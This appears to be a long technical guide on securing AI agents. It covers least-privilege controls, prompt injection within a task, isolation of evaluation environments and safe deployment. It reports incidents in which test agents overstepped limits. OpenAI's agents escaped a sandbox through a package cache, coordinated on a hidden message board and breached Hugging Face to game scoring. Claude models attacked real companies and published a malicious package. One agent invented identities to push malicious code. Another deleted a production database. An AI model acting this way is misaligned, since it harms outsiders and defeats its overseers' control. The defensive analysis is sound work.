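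Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks without attacks. They measured the share of tool calls and arguments that were correct. With SEAgent, this share rose from 70.3% to 74.7% on tasks that needed one tool, fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on tasks that needed two, and rose from 63.4% to 67.9% on longer tasks. SEAgent wrongly refused 5.1% of the longer tasks and none of the others. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates tools from one another, wrongly refused 18.3% of the two-tool tasks.

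In a second test, Ji and colleagues turned on SEAgent's memory, which carries selected information from one request to the next. The average score fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which they describe as modest, but the score on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

SEAgent's 0% attack success rate and its low rate of false refusals therefore come from different tasks. A system that refused every sensitive write would also score 0% on attacks, so judging SEAgent requires knowing how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks it lets an agent finish, and that figure is missing. AgentDojo is also older than Progent and SEAgent, and its standard attacks were not designed to exploit their weaknesses. The results support using controls of this kind, but an attacker who knows the policy could look for harmful calls that it permits.

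### When models choose the stronger tool

An agent may also use more power than its task needs even when no attacker is involved. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records, and any of six tools can complete the task. Three are ordinary tools that follow the normal procedure. The other three are more powerful, including one that writes directly to the employee database without the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error.

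Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this choice more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after two in 35.

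General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that the headline rate can mislead. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0%, yet it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. It usually did so after each ordinary tool had failed once, which the original measure doesn't count, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.5%, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually reported the errors and stopped.

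They also tested whether labeling each tool with its privilege level helps. On Qwen3.5-397B, labels cut the headline rate from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%, because it mostly tried ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. When the researchers added an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry after errors, that share rose to 51.1%.

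These are simulations with a few interchangeable tools, and newer models may choose differently. The company can avoid the problem by not giving the invoice agent a tool that writes directly to the database. This is harder with a general-purpose agent, which may need the powerful tool for its next task.

#### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege for agents whose needs change. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within a range that its owner has set. Each borrowed permission draws on a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is:

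cost = s × Σ(h × w)

The sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s depends on how many of three things the session has: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change or send something outside. It is 1.5 for one and 3 for two. The system never allows a session to have all three.

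In one example, a coding agent has read bug reports from the public, which are untrusted input. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to the public code adds a second risk, so the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that borrows both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. An agent that reads first, borrows write access only when it has a fix, and returns both permissions early uses 93.

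These figures illustrate the proposal and are not test results. The scheme assumes that agents will respond to visible costs, but the experiment with labelled tools suggests that information alone often only delays the use of a powerful tool. The enforced limits would probably have to provide most of the protection. They restrict how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can leak a file within seconds of getting access.

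The invoice agent would have the forbidden combination, because it reads untrusted invoices that contain sensitive data and writes drafts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest handling such cases with an approved exception or by passing cleaned data to a separate session. The company could have one session read the invoice and output only the supplier's number and the amount. A second session, which never receives the invoice's text, would write the draft. A hostile invoice could still change the amount, but any instructions in it would not reach the session that writes the draft.

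### Passing on less authority

When one agent gives work to another, the second should receive no more authority than the first has, and usually less. In the invoice agent's case, the company delegates one invoice to the agent, which delegates the reading to a sub-agent:

| | Can read | Can write | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's invoice service | Invoices from all 300 suppliers | Drafts for any supplier | None |
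| Invoice agent | Supplier 1042's invoices | One draft of up to £5,000 | 15 minutes |
| Reading sub-agent | One invoice | Nothing | 5 minutes |

When an agent creates another agent, the new one gets only permissions that it needs and that its creator already holds. If a hostile invoice hijacks the sub-agent that reads it, that sub-agent cannot create a helper with permission to write drafts, because it does not have that permission itself.

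Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that cryptographically prevent a holder from removing restrictions but let the holder add more before passing the token on. In some designs, a model chooses the restrictions. If it chooses badly, the sub-agent may get more access than it needs, but never more than its parent has. AWS roles don't narrow this way by themselves, because a second role can grant broader permissions than the first.

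Limits on quantity have to be shared among sub-agents. If the invoice agent creates five sub-agents and each can write one £5,000 draft, together they can draft £25,000. Under elastic least privilege, sub-agents draw on their parent's budget. The design leaves open how to divide authority along longer chains of agents, such as those that include agents with different owners.

Narrower tokens also don't stop one agent from getting another to act for it. Ji and colleagues showed this in a simulated home with a search agent and a lock agent. The search agent had no tool for unlocking the door, so it asked the lock agent to unlock it, and the lock agent did. This is an example of the confused deputy problem. SEAgent blocks the unlocking because it tracks the path from the untrusted search agent through the lock agent to the door. A token system would block it only if the lock agent had to act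 under the requesting agent's authority.

The reading sub-agent can mislead its parent in a similar way, for example by reporting that a £400 invoice is for £4,900, even though it cannot write a draft.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A fixed rule always returns the same decision for the same call, and engineers can test it before any agent runs. But it can make the wrong decision in cases nobody foresaw. If supplier 1042 moves to a new bank, the Cedar rule blocks every correct draft until the finance department updates its list. A language model could read the supplier's letter about the change and permit the draft, but it might also accept a forged letter.

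*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes using a language model to judge which permissions a task needs. It builds on task-based access control, in which permissions last only as long as the task and each one is a set of pairs of a tool and a type of action. The invoice agent would need to read from the invoice store and write to the payments table. Using a model as the judge lets the system handle tasks for which nobody has written a rule. However, the pairs do not include amounts or recipients, so even a perfect choice of pairs would allow the £400 draft to the attacker's account.

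Ji and colleagues point out that injected text can compromise the defending model as well as the agent, so it matters what that model reads. PAuth's model reads only the user's task and the tool descriptions, so a hostile web page or invoice cannot reach it. Progent's model also reads tool results, which is why its changes need a solver and an approval step.

For most companies, the safest combination is probably to use fixed rules to set the outer limit on calls and a model only to refuse more of them. If the model is wrong, it may block good work or miss a bad call, but it cannot permit anything the rules forbid. The hypothetical company could have a model compare each draft with the supplier's past invoices. If the supplier normally charges about £400, the model might hold the £4,900 draft that the Cedar rule permits.

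### Attacks that stay within the task

Task-level limits do not solve prompt injection, because an attacker can often get what they want through calls that the task requires. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a design that plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any outside text. In one example, a homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, so the agent gave the attacker access instead.

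CaMeL can also restrict where untrusted data may go. But the daughter's real ID came from the same message, so a rule that kept the message's contents away from the lock would have blocked her too. The homeowner could have avoided the problem by typing in the ID or choosing his daughter from a list.

A hostile supplier has similar options against the invoice agent:

| Attack | Why the task allows it | What could catch it |
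|---|---|---|
| Inflate the amount | The agent has to read the amount from the invoice | A purchase order or the person who approves payments |
| Put confidential data in the payment reference, which the supplier will see | A draft needs a reference | A rule that accepts only the invoice number |
| Have the agent tell the approver that someone has already checked the invoice | The agent's summary is text, not a tool call | An approver who checks the original records |

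*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* makes the same criticism of Progent, that its rules cover tool calls but not attacks on the agent's written output. A gateway has this limitation too, unless it also checks what the agent tells people.

The protection also fails if an attacker can change the task itself, because PAuth relies on the user to review each task carefully before signing it. If an attacker replaces Citi with John in the text and the user doesn't notice, Chase will accept the payment to John and question the correct payment to Citi.

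Users can also give others control of the task without realising it. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, anyone who controls Alice's account can write part of the task. Progent would still ask for approval before adding new permissions, but the request would look reasonable because the user did ask for everything on the list.

The company can protect the invoice agent's task by having the intake program fill in a fixed form with the supplier's number and the name of the invoice file. The form should contain no text from the invoice or the email it came with. If an engineer later adds a model-written summary of that email to the form, and the gateway or the agent treats it as part of the task, suppliers will be able to influence the limits meant to contain them.

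## Isolating evaluation and training environments

The £5,000 limit on the invoice agent's drafts makes sense because the company knows the agent's job and roughly what the model behind it can do. A team evaluating a new model is still finding out what it can do, and a team training a model keeps changing it. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unauthorised actions against outsiders. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, Anthropic believed access was off when it was on, and AISI had deliberately left it on.

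### Why tests need strong containment

Developers usually release a model with classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and responses. Testers often switch these filters off to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI did so for ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the company added the program and standing instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the incident, but it suggests that testing a model without its usual safeguards removes a lot of protection, which the environment then has to provide.

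Testers can also underestimate a new model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. In September, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, because the model can do damage during testing.

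Some test tasks have no legitimate solution. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another while looking for ways around the test. Agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer OpenAI let them reason. Some of AISI's prompts also led agents to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. Broken tasks are only part of the explanation, though, since agents also overstepped in some AISI runs where they had everything they needed.

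Rare behaviour is likely to occur somewhere in a large test. If one run in 10,000 goes outside its limits, a test with 20,000 independent runs has about an 86% chance of including at least one such run (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). A reviewer who reads 100 transcripts chosen at random has only about a 1% chance of finding one.

In training, a gap in the boundary can also change the model. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, so if an agent completes one by tampering with its infrastructure, the reward makes tampering more likely. OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July incident. Closing the gap later does not remove what the model has learned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore calls for stronger containment at every stage of training.

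### Building the environment

OpenAI's repairs after July, together with the account layout described earlier, suggest building the environment in this order:

1. Create a dedicated account that holds nothing valuable.
2. Keep production credentials out of it.
3. Run each agent in its own virtual machine.
4. Deny outbound traffic by default.
5. Add private endpoints for the few cloud services that the test needs.
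6. Give the environment its own copy of any package mirror or cache.

A separate account comes first because it limits the damage if everything inside it fails, but a production credential stored there would undo that separation. For example, an engineer in a hurry might copy the production settings into the test environment without removing the payment system's key.

A virtual machine isolates an agent from other programs on the same physical machine better than a container does. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape into other containers. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, to get out. OpenAI used containers for agents in one research environment before July, and afterwards required small virtual machines for all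 workloads there. Neither containers nor virtual machines block a network connection that the operator has left open.

Outbound traffic, or egress, needs its own controls. As with permissions, it is safer to deny everything and list the exceptions. OpenAI now enforces network limits both at the sandbox (the isolated machine that runs the agent's code) and across the cluster of machines that hosts the sandboxes. An agent must not be able to change either set of limits. During the July incident, agents with stolen credentials created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet, in OpenAI's cloud environment. On AWS, a service control policy could stop roles in the test accounts from changing firewalls, routes and gateways.

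A private endpoint connects a private network to one service without crossing the public internet. The evaluation version of the invoice agent would need one for the storage service that holds its test invoices and another for the model. The storage service also holds other companies' files, so an agent with a credential for somebody else's bucket could send data there unless a policy restricts the endpoint to the company's own buckets.

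The last step is to supply the software packages that agents need when they write or run code. A package cache needs internet access because it fetches each package when someone first requests it, then keeps a copy. A mirror can work offline because it holds packages that another process has already copied in, so a read-only mirror is safer for a test. If the mirror lacks a required package, the task becomes impossible, so testers should complete the intended solution themselves before they let agents try.

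A package mirror shared by evaluation and production is a possible route between the two. If many runs share a mirror and agents can write to it, they can also use it to pass messages between runs. A separate mirror for each of 1,000 runs would be expensive, but a team can instead put the packages on the disk image from which every test machine starts.

### Direct and transitive paths

A direct path runs from the agent's machine to a destination with nothing in between. A transitive path goes through an intermediate system that the agent is allowed to reach. In this diagram, the X marks a connection that the firewall blocks:

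```
Direct:      agent's machine  --X-->  internet

Transitive:  agent's machine  ----->  package cache  ----->  internet

Transitive:  agent in run A   ----->  package cache  ----->  agent in run B
```

A firewall rule on the agent's machine controls only the first arrow in each line. To find the transitive paths, an engineer has to list every system the agent can reach, then every system those can reach, and continue until the list stops growing. For the invoice agent's evaluation, part of the list might look like this:

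| Service the agent may use | What that service can reach | Where a flaw or broad permission could lead |
|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Public package sites | The rest of the internet |
| Web cache | Approved websites | Sites where anyone can post or store data |
| Central log service | Logs from every account | Records of real invoices |
| Release pipeline | The production account | Code running in production |

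Some paths on the list are usable only if a service has a flaw. A package cache should fetch only packages, but a single flaw in its software could let an agent browse the web through it. The company can remove the onward connection, for example by replacing the cache with a mirror. If it keeps the connection, it should treat the service as part of the boundary and protect it as carefully as a firewall.

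### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. Each run had its own container, and the ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access. They could install packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a package cache that OpenAI hosted on its own infrastructure. Artifactory had internet access to fetch packages.

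The separate containers therefore all depended on one service. Many also used one shared credential for it, by design. Agents were supposed to use the credential to get packages, but they could also use it to leave files in Artifactory without exploiting any flaw. The technical report traces how agents used these shared parts:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with no internet access receives a task that depends on online files. It tries to reach them through Artifactory and fails. |
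| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Others find such notes and add their own, which creates a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices the message board and some of the forbidden access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
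| 4–7 July | Agents' heavy use makes Artifactory fail. Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the service, remove the shared credential from new workloads and resume the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents exploit other flaws in the rebuilt service to reach the internet, and start a new message board. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and break into its production systems. |
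| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who caused it. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual requests involving Artifactory's identities. Staff begin to stop the runs. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and discloses its own role. |

OpenAI staff saw part of the problem in late May, on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

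The repair in early July closed the flaw that agents had used to become administrators, but agents could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. They found another way through in less than two days. Removing the shared credential did not stop the messages either, because agents found a way to leave them without a credential. A mirror with no internet access would have removed this route to the internet without anyone having to find each flaw first.

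The rebuild also didn't change the model. According to OpenAI, the agents that started the second message board ran on a model that had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. That training probably made the agents more likely to look for the same kind of route again.

#### How isolated runs became a group

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging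 Face.

Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked, so they could get credit for tasks they could not solve. Their evidence is unusually good for an outside review, since they had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted.

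Only a small share of the agents took part, but once one agent found a credential or a route to the internet, the others could get it from the board. If each run had used its own read-only copy of the packages, each agent would have had to find these on its own.

#### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production machines, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on four other outside services, two of them only to read data. They took over a customer's container on the cloud platform Modal, but Modal confirmed that its own isolation held. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

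The agents reached well beyond the test environment, though they did not affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a central store and became administrators of a research cluster. In a separate run that day, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also notes, agents found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Replacing the machines would not have been enough to keep agents out if the old keys still worked.

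The alert concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face detected that attack itself. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved that system using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is biased in the system's favour.

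#### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI now restricts outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations. The restrictions also cover routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached web service that some of them need. Supporting services have to be isolated, restricted or replaced, and OpenAI has removed Artifactory from this research environment.

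The design assumes that agents may take over a machine or even an entire cluster, and it aims to leave them few or no paths out. This is better than relying on Artifactory to have no unknown flaws, as the earlier design did. But the cached web service is still an intermediate system, and a flaw in it could matter as much as the flaws in Artifactory did. OpenAI was still building some of the controls when it published the list in August, and the published description does not show that the design works.

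The changes have slowed OpenAI's research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company paused research workloads that could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. Some were still paused in late August while staff moved them to environments that met the new requirements.

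### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs, the earliest from April. All three involved environments supplied by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers.

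In the exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The machines actually had open access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, so Claude didn't need to defeat any network control to reach the internet.

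In the first incident, Irregular had invented a company whose name turned out to match a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target in four runs and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, believing that the registry was part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

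In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives more detail about the first case. The instructions gave the agent the target's name and internal addresses, and most runs stayed at those addresses. Irregular had checked the name beforehand but missed the domain because few people knew of it. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to detect because the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that would look like an attack anywhere else.

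A supplier's mistake can also affect many customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that their models had reached the public internet in Irregular's tests, according to The Record. Irregular has not published a total, but it attributes the later disclosures to the same underlying issue. An evaluation supplier is thus a shared dependency, much like a shared package service, even if its customers use separate accounts.

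#### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Claude had instructions to attack a target and a false assurance that every target was simulated. This explanation fits the third incident well but the first less well, because in all four runs of the first incident, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. Anthropic concedes that the line between the two kinds of failure is not sharp, and that how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour.

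OpenAI's technical report attributes its incident both to the agents' misaligned behaviour and to controls that the company needed to strengthen. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about the report, paraphrases this conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. This seems right, because the agents had to defeat restrictions to get out, and some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised.

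The difference affects which repairs are enough. Checking the network settings would probably have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, because Claude used access that was already open. In OpenAI's environment, the direct connection was already closed, but agents kept looking until they found another, so a boundary for such agents has to withstand a deliberate search for flaws. The network should block the connection in both cases.

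### Internet access left open on purpose

AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times in July 2026, with seven models and two simulated networks. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. It had also arranged for the developers' classifiers to be off. The agents ran in virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has not found that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

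Incidents occurred in 8.2% of AISI's runs, almost 2,000 times the share in Anthropic's review. This does not mean that AISI's agents were that much more dangerous, because Anthropic's review covered a wide range of cybersecurity evaluations, while AISI ran one difficult challenge with open access throughout. AISI's runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Disposable machines could not prevent this because the messages were stored outside them.

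No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. The sandbox kept agents away from AISI's systems, but the open connection let them contact anyone outside AISI. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, after general monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

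Open internet access can make tests more realistic because attackers use the internet, and Irregular maintains that tests without it can miss the risks they are meant to measure. But a test may need only part of what the internet provides. Testers can supply tools in advance if agents need to download them, and a stored copy of selected pages may be enough if agents need to search for information. AISI now plans to give its simulated networks narrower controls and to require a justification for internet access in each case. This seems a better default than open access, although it will make some tests less realistic.

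### Why access policies do not protect outsiders

The policies in the hypothetical company's AWS organization control its own principals and resources. If one of the company's agents finds a stranger's password online and logs in to the stranger's server, the server accepts the password because it is valid, and AWS never checks the request against the company's IAM policies. This could happen even if the company's policies were perfect, and its logs might show only an outbound connection.

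The agents in these incidents often used existing weaknesses. At Hugging Face, they began with user credentials exposed in a public dataset. In Anthropic's cases, Claude exploited weak passwords and services that required no login. Outside organisations can fix such weaknesses, but an evaluation team cannot count on them to do so. When Anthropic contacted two of the affected organisations, neither had noticed the intrusion.

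Egress control therefore protects outsiders as well as the company's data. A list of permitted websites gives only partial protection, because many ordinary sites let users upload files or run programs. In May, some of OpenAI's agents were allowed to access the web through a central cache. They found exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and a small relay on Hugging Face, so their permission to visit that site also let them send requests to others. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July attack.

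A safer rule would let agents read selected pages but not submit anything. An agent can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests. For high-risk tests, storing copies of the pages inside the environment avoids this problem because no request leaves it.

The invoice agent is much less dangerous than an agent trained to find security flaws, but its evaluation can affect outsiders too. Suppose the agent is allowed to email suppliers with questions, and the test data includes an invented supplier whose email address belongs to a real business. The agent would send that business questions about false invoices. The company can prevent this by using domain names reserved for testing and directing all outgoing mail to a dummy server.

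### The check before each evaluation

The team should run this check immediately before the evaluation, using the same machine image, credentials and network that the agents will use.

**Attempt every forbidden route from inside.** For the invoice agent, the test script could try these:

| Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|
| Open a public website by its name and by its numeric address | Refused |
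| Ask the package mirror for something outside its collection | Refused |
| Leave a file in the mirror and read it from another run | Refused |
| Log in to the production payment system | Refused |
| Send email to an outside address | Delivered only to the dummy server |
| Change the firewall or create a public address | Refused |

The team should repeat the attempts from every machine the agent can reach, including any it is supposed to break into. Anthropic found that open access extended to machines Claude accessed as part of the exercise, so testing only from the starting machine could miss it.

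A test script covers only known flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, and agents still found a way out. Engineers can partly make up for this by running the same script from inside each supporting service, as if an agent had already taken it over. This would have shown that Artifactory could reach the internet, even if nobody knew how an agent might exploit Artifactory.

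The team should list every credential in the machine's files, settings and memory, and in any shared storage, and record what each one permits. The invoice agent's test machine should have a temporary credential for its own test files and none for production. The team should also check whether each credential is shared with another run and whether it allows writing. Those two checks would have drawn attention to OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential.

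**Customers should confirm the vendor's configuration.** Irregular now plans to document each challenge's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also plans to recheck its scenarios before every run, because someone may since have registered a domain that matches one in the scenario. The document should state whether internet access is on, which addresses are in scope and who is watching the logs. Customers should also run the network test themselves in the vendor's environment, because Anthropic and Irregular could both have approved a document stating "no internet access" while the machines were still connected.

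The prompt should match the access the agent actually has. If access is on for a good reason, the prompt should tell the agent that it can reach real systems and must leave them alone. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its cases, but AISI's and OpenAI's experience suggests that prompt wording should not be the only protection.

The company and the vendor should each have a named person on duty with the authority to stop the run for as long as agents are running. That person should not need proof of harm before acting. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using Artifactory in unintended ways but let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

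The person also needs a command that stops every copy of the run and prevents new ones from starting. The team should test it on a harmless run first. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym within hours of the alert, but they did not fully block new runs until the next day.

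## Letting agents change production systems

A team can isolate an evaluation environment from nearly everything, but a production system has to accept changes. If an agent writes those changes, the company needs a deployment process whose steps the agent cannot skip, and a way to recover when a bad change gets through.

### From a proposal to a live change

Suppose the hypothetical company wants every draft payment to include a purchase order number. Its coding agent has to add a column to the payments table and change the invoice agent's program. The change could reach production in these steps:

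1. The agent writes and tests the change in the development account, using invented invoices.
2. It opens a change request, which shows every line that would differ. It cannot merge the request itself.
3. Automated checks test the program, compare any new access policy with the old one, and look for operations that remove data.
4. The deployment pipeline installs the change in the evaluation account and runs it on a copy of the production table's structure.
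5. If the change includes something the company cannot undo, a person has to approve it.
6. A deployment role applies the change in production. Its trust policy accepts only the pipeline, so the agent cannot assume the role.

The separate role stops the agent from changing production directly, but the agent could still write a harmful change that the role then applies, so the checks have to catch it. If the tests are stored with the program, the agent could remove a failing test in the same request as the change. A person should therefore review any edit to the checks or to the pipeline's settings. The pipeline should also install exactly the version that passed, so that the agent can't alter it after approval.

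Replit, whose platform lets people build apps by describing them to an agent, documents a similar process. Its agent can change the development database but not the production one. When the user publishes the app, Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test them on a temporary copy of production. It applies them only after the user approves. The user still needs to approve with some care, because if the agent has renamed a column, Replit drops the column's data unless the user confirms that it is a rename.

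### Which changes need a person

An action belongs in step 5 if the company could not use something outside the agent's reach to restore the previous state before the harm became serious.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Install a new version of the invoice agent | Yes, by reinstalling the old one | Automated checks |
| Add an empty column | Yes | Automated checks |
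| Write a draft payment | Yes, until someone approves it | Fixed rules on the draft |
| Pay a supplier | Often not | A person in finance |
| Delete a table that holds data | Only from a backup | A person |
| Delete a backup or an encryption key | Usually not | Two people |
| Send invoices outside the company | No | A person |
| Turn off backups or logging | Yes, but later damage may be permanent | A person |

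The last row is easy to overlook because turning off backups destroys nothing at the time. But if an agent turns them off on Monday, a mistaken deletion on Friday may be permanent.

People read approval requests only if there are few of them. Suppose a company's agents propose 200 production changes a month and a careful review takes 10 minutes. Reviewing every change takes about 33 hours a month, and a busy reviewer will start to skim. If only six of the changes are irreversible, and only those require approval, the reviews take one hour.

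The best way to shorten the list of actions that need approval is to make more actions reversible. If a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours, someone who sees a notice can cancel it, and routine deletions may not need approval in advance. But delays can cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a support thread at the cloud provider Railway, a customer kept repeating a deletion because the storage volume was still listed during the 48-hour delay. An agent might do the same, or try something more drastic, so the service should respond that the deletion is pending.

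Approval has to come from an identity that the agent cannot use. A prompt to type "yes" or the name of a database slows a person down, but an agent with a shell can type it too. For years, Prisma, which makes database tools, had a command that offered to erase a database after a single keystroke. When the tool detects an agent, it now refuses the most destructive commands until a person consents. This doesn't protect against agents it fails to detect, and Prisma, which is promoting a new version, admits that such measures are not enough.

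The person approving a change also needs accurate information about it, so the pipeline should generate the approval request from the change itself. The request should include the environment, the resource's name, the number of records affected and the time of the last backup. If the agent writes the summary, any error in its understanding of the change will probably appear there too.

### The PocketOS deletion

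On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. By his account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.

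The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete production data. A single request took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the volume-level backups stored with it.

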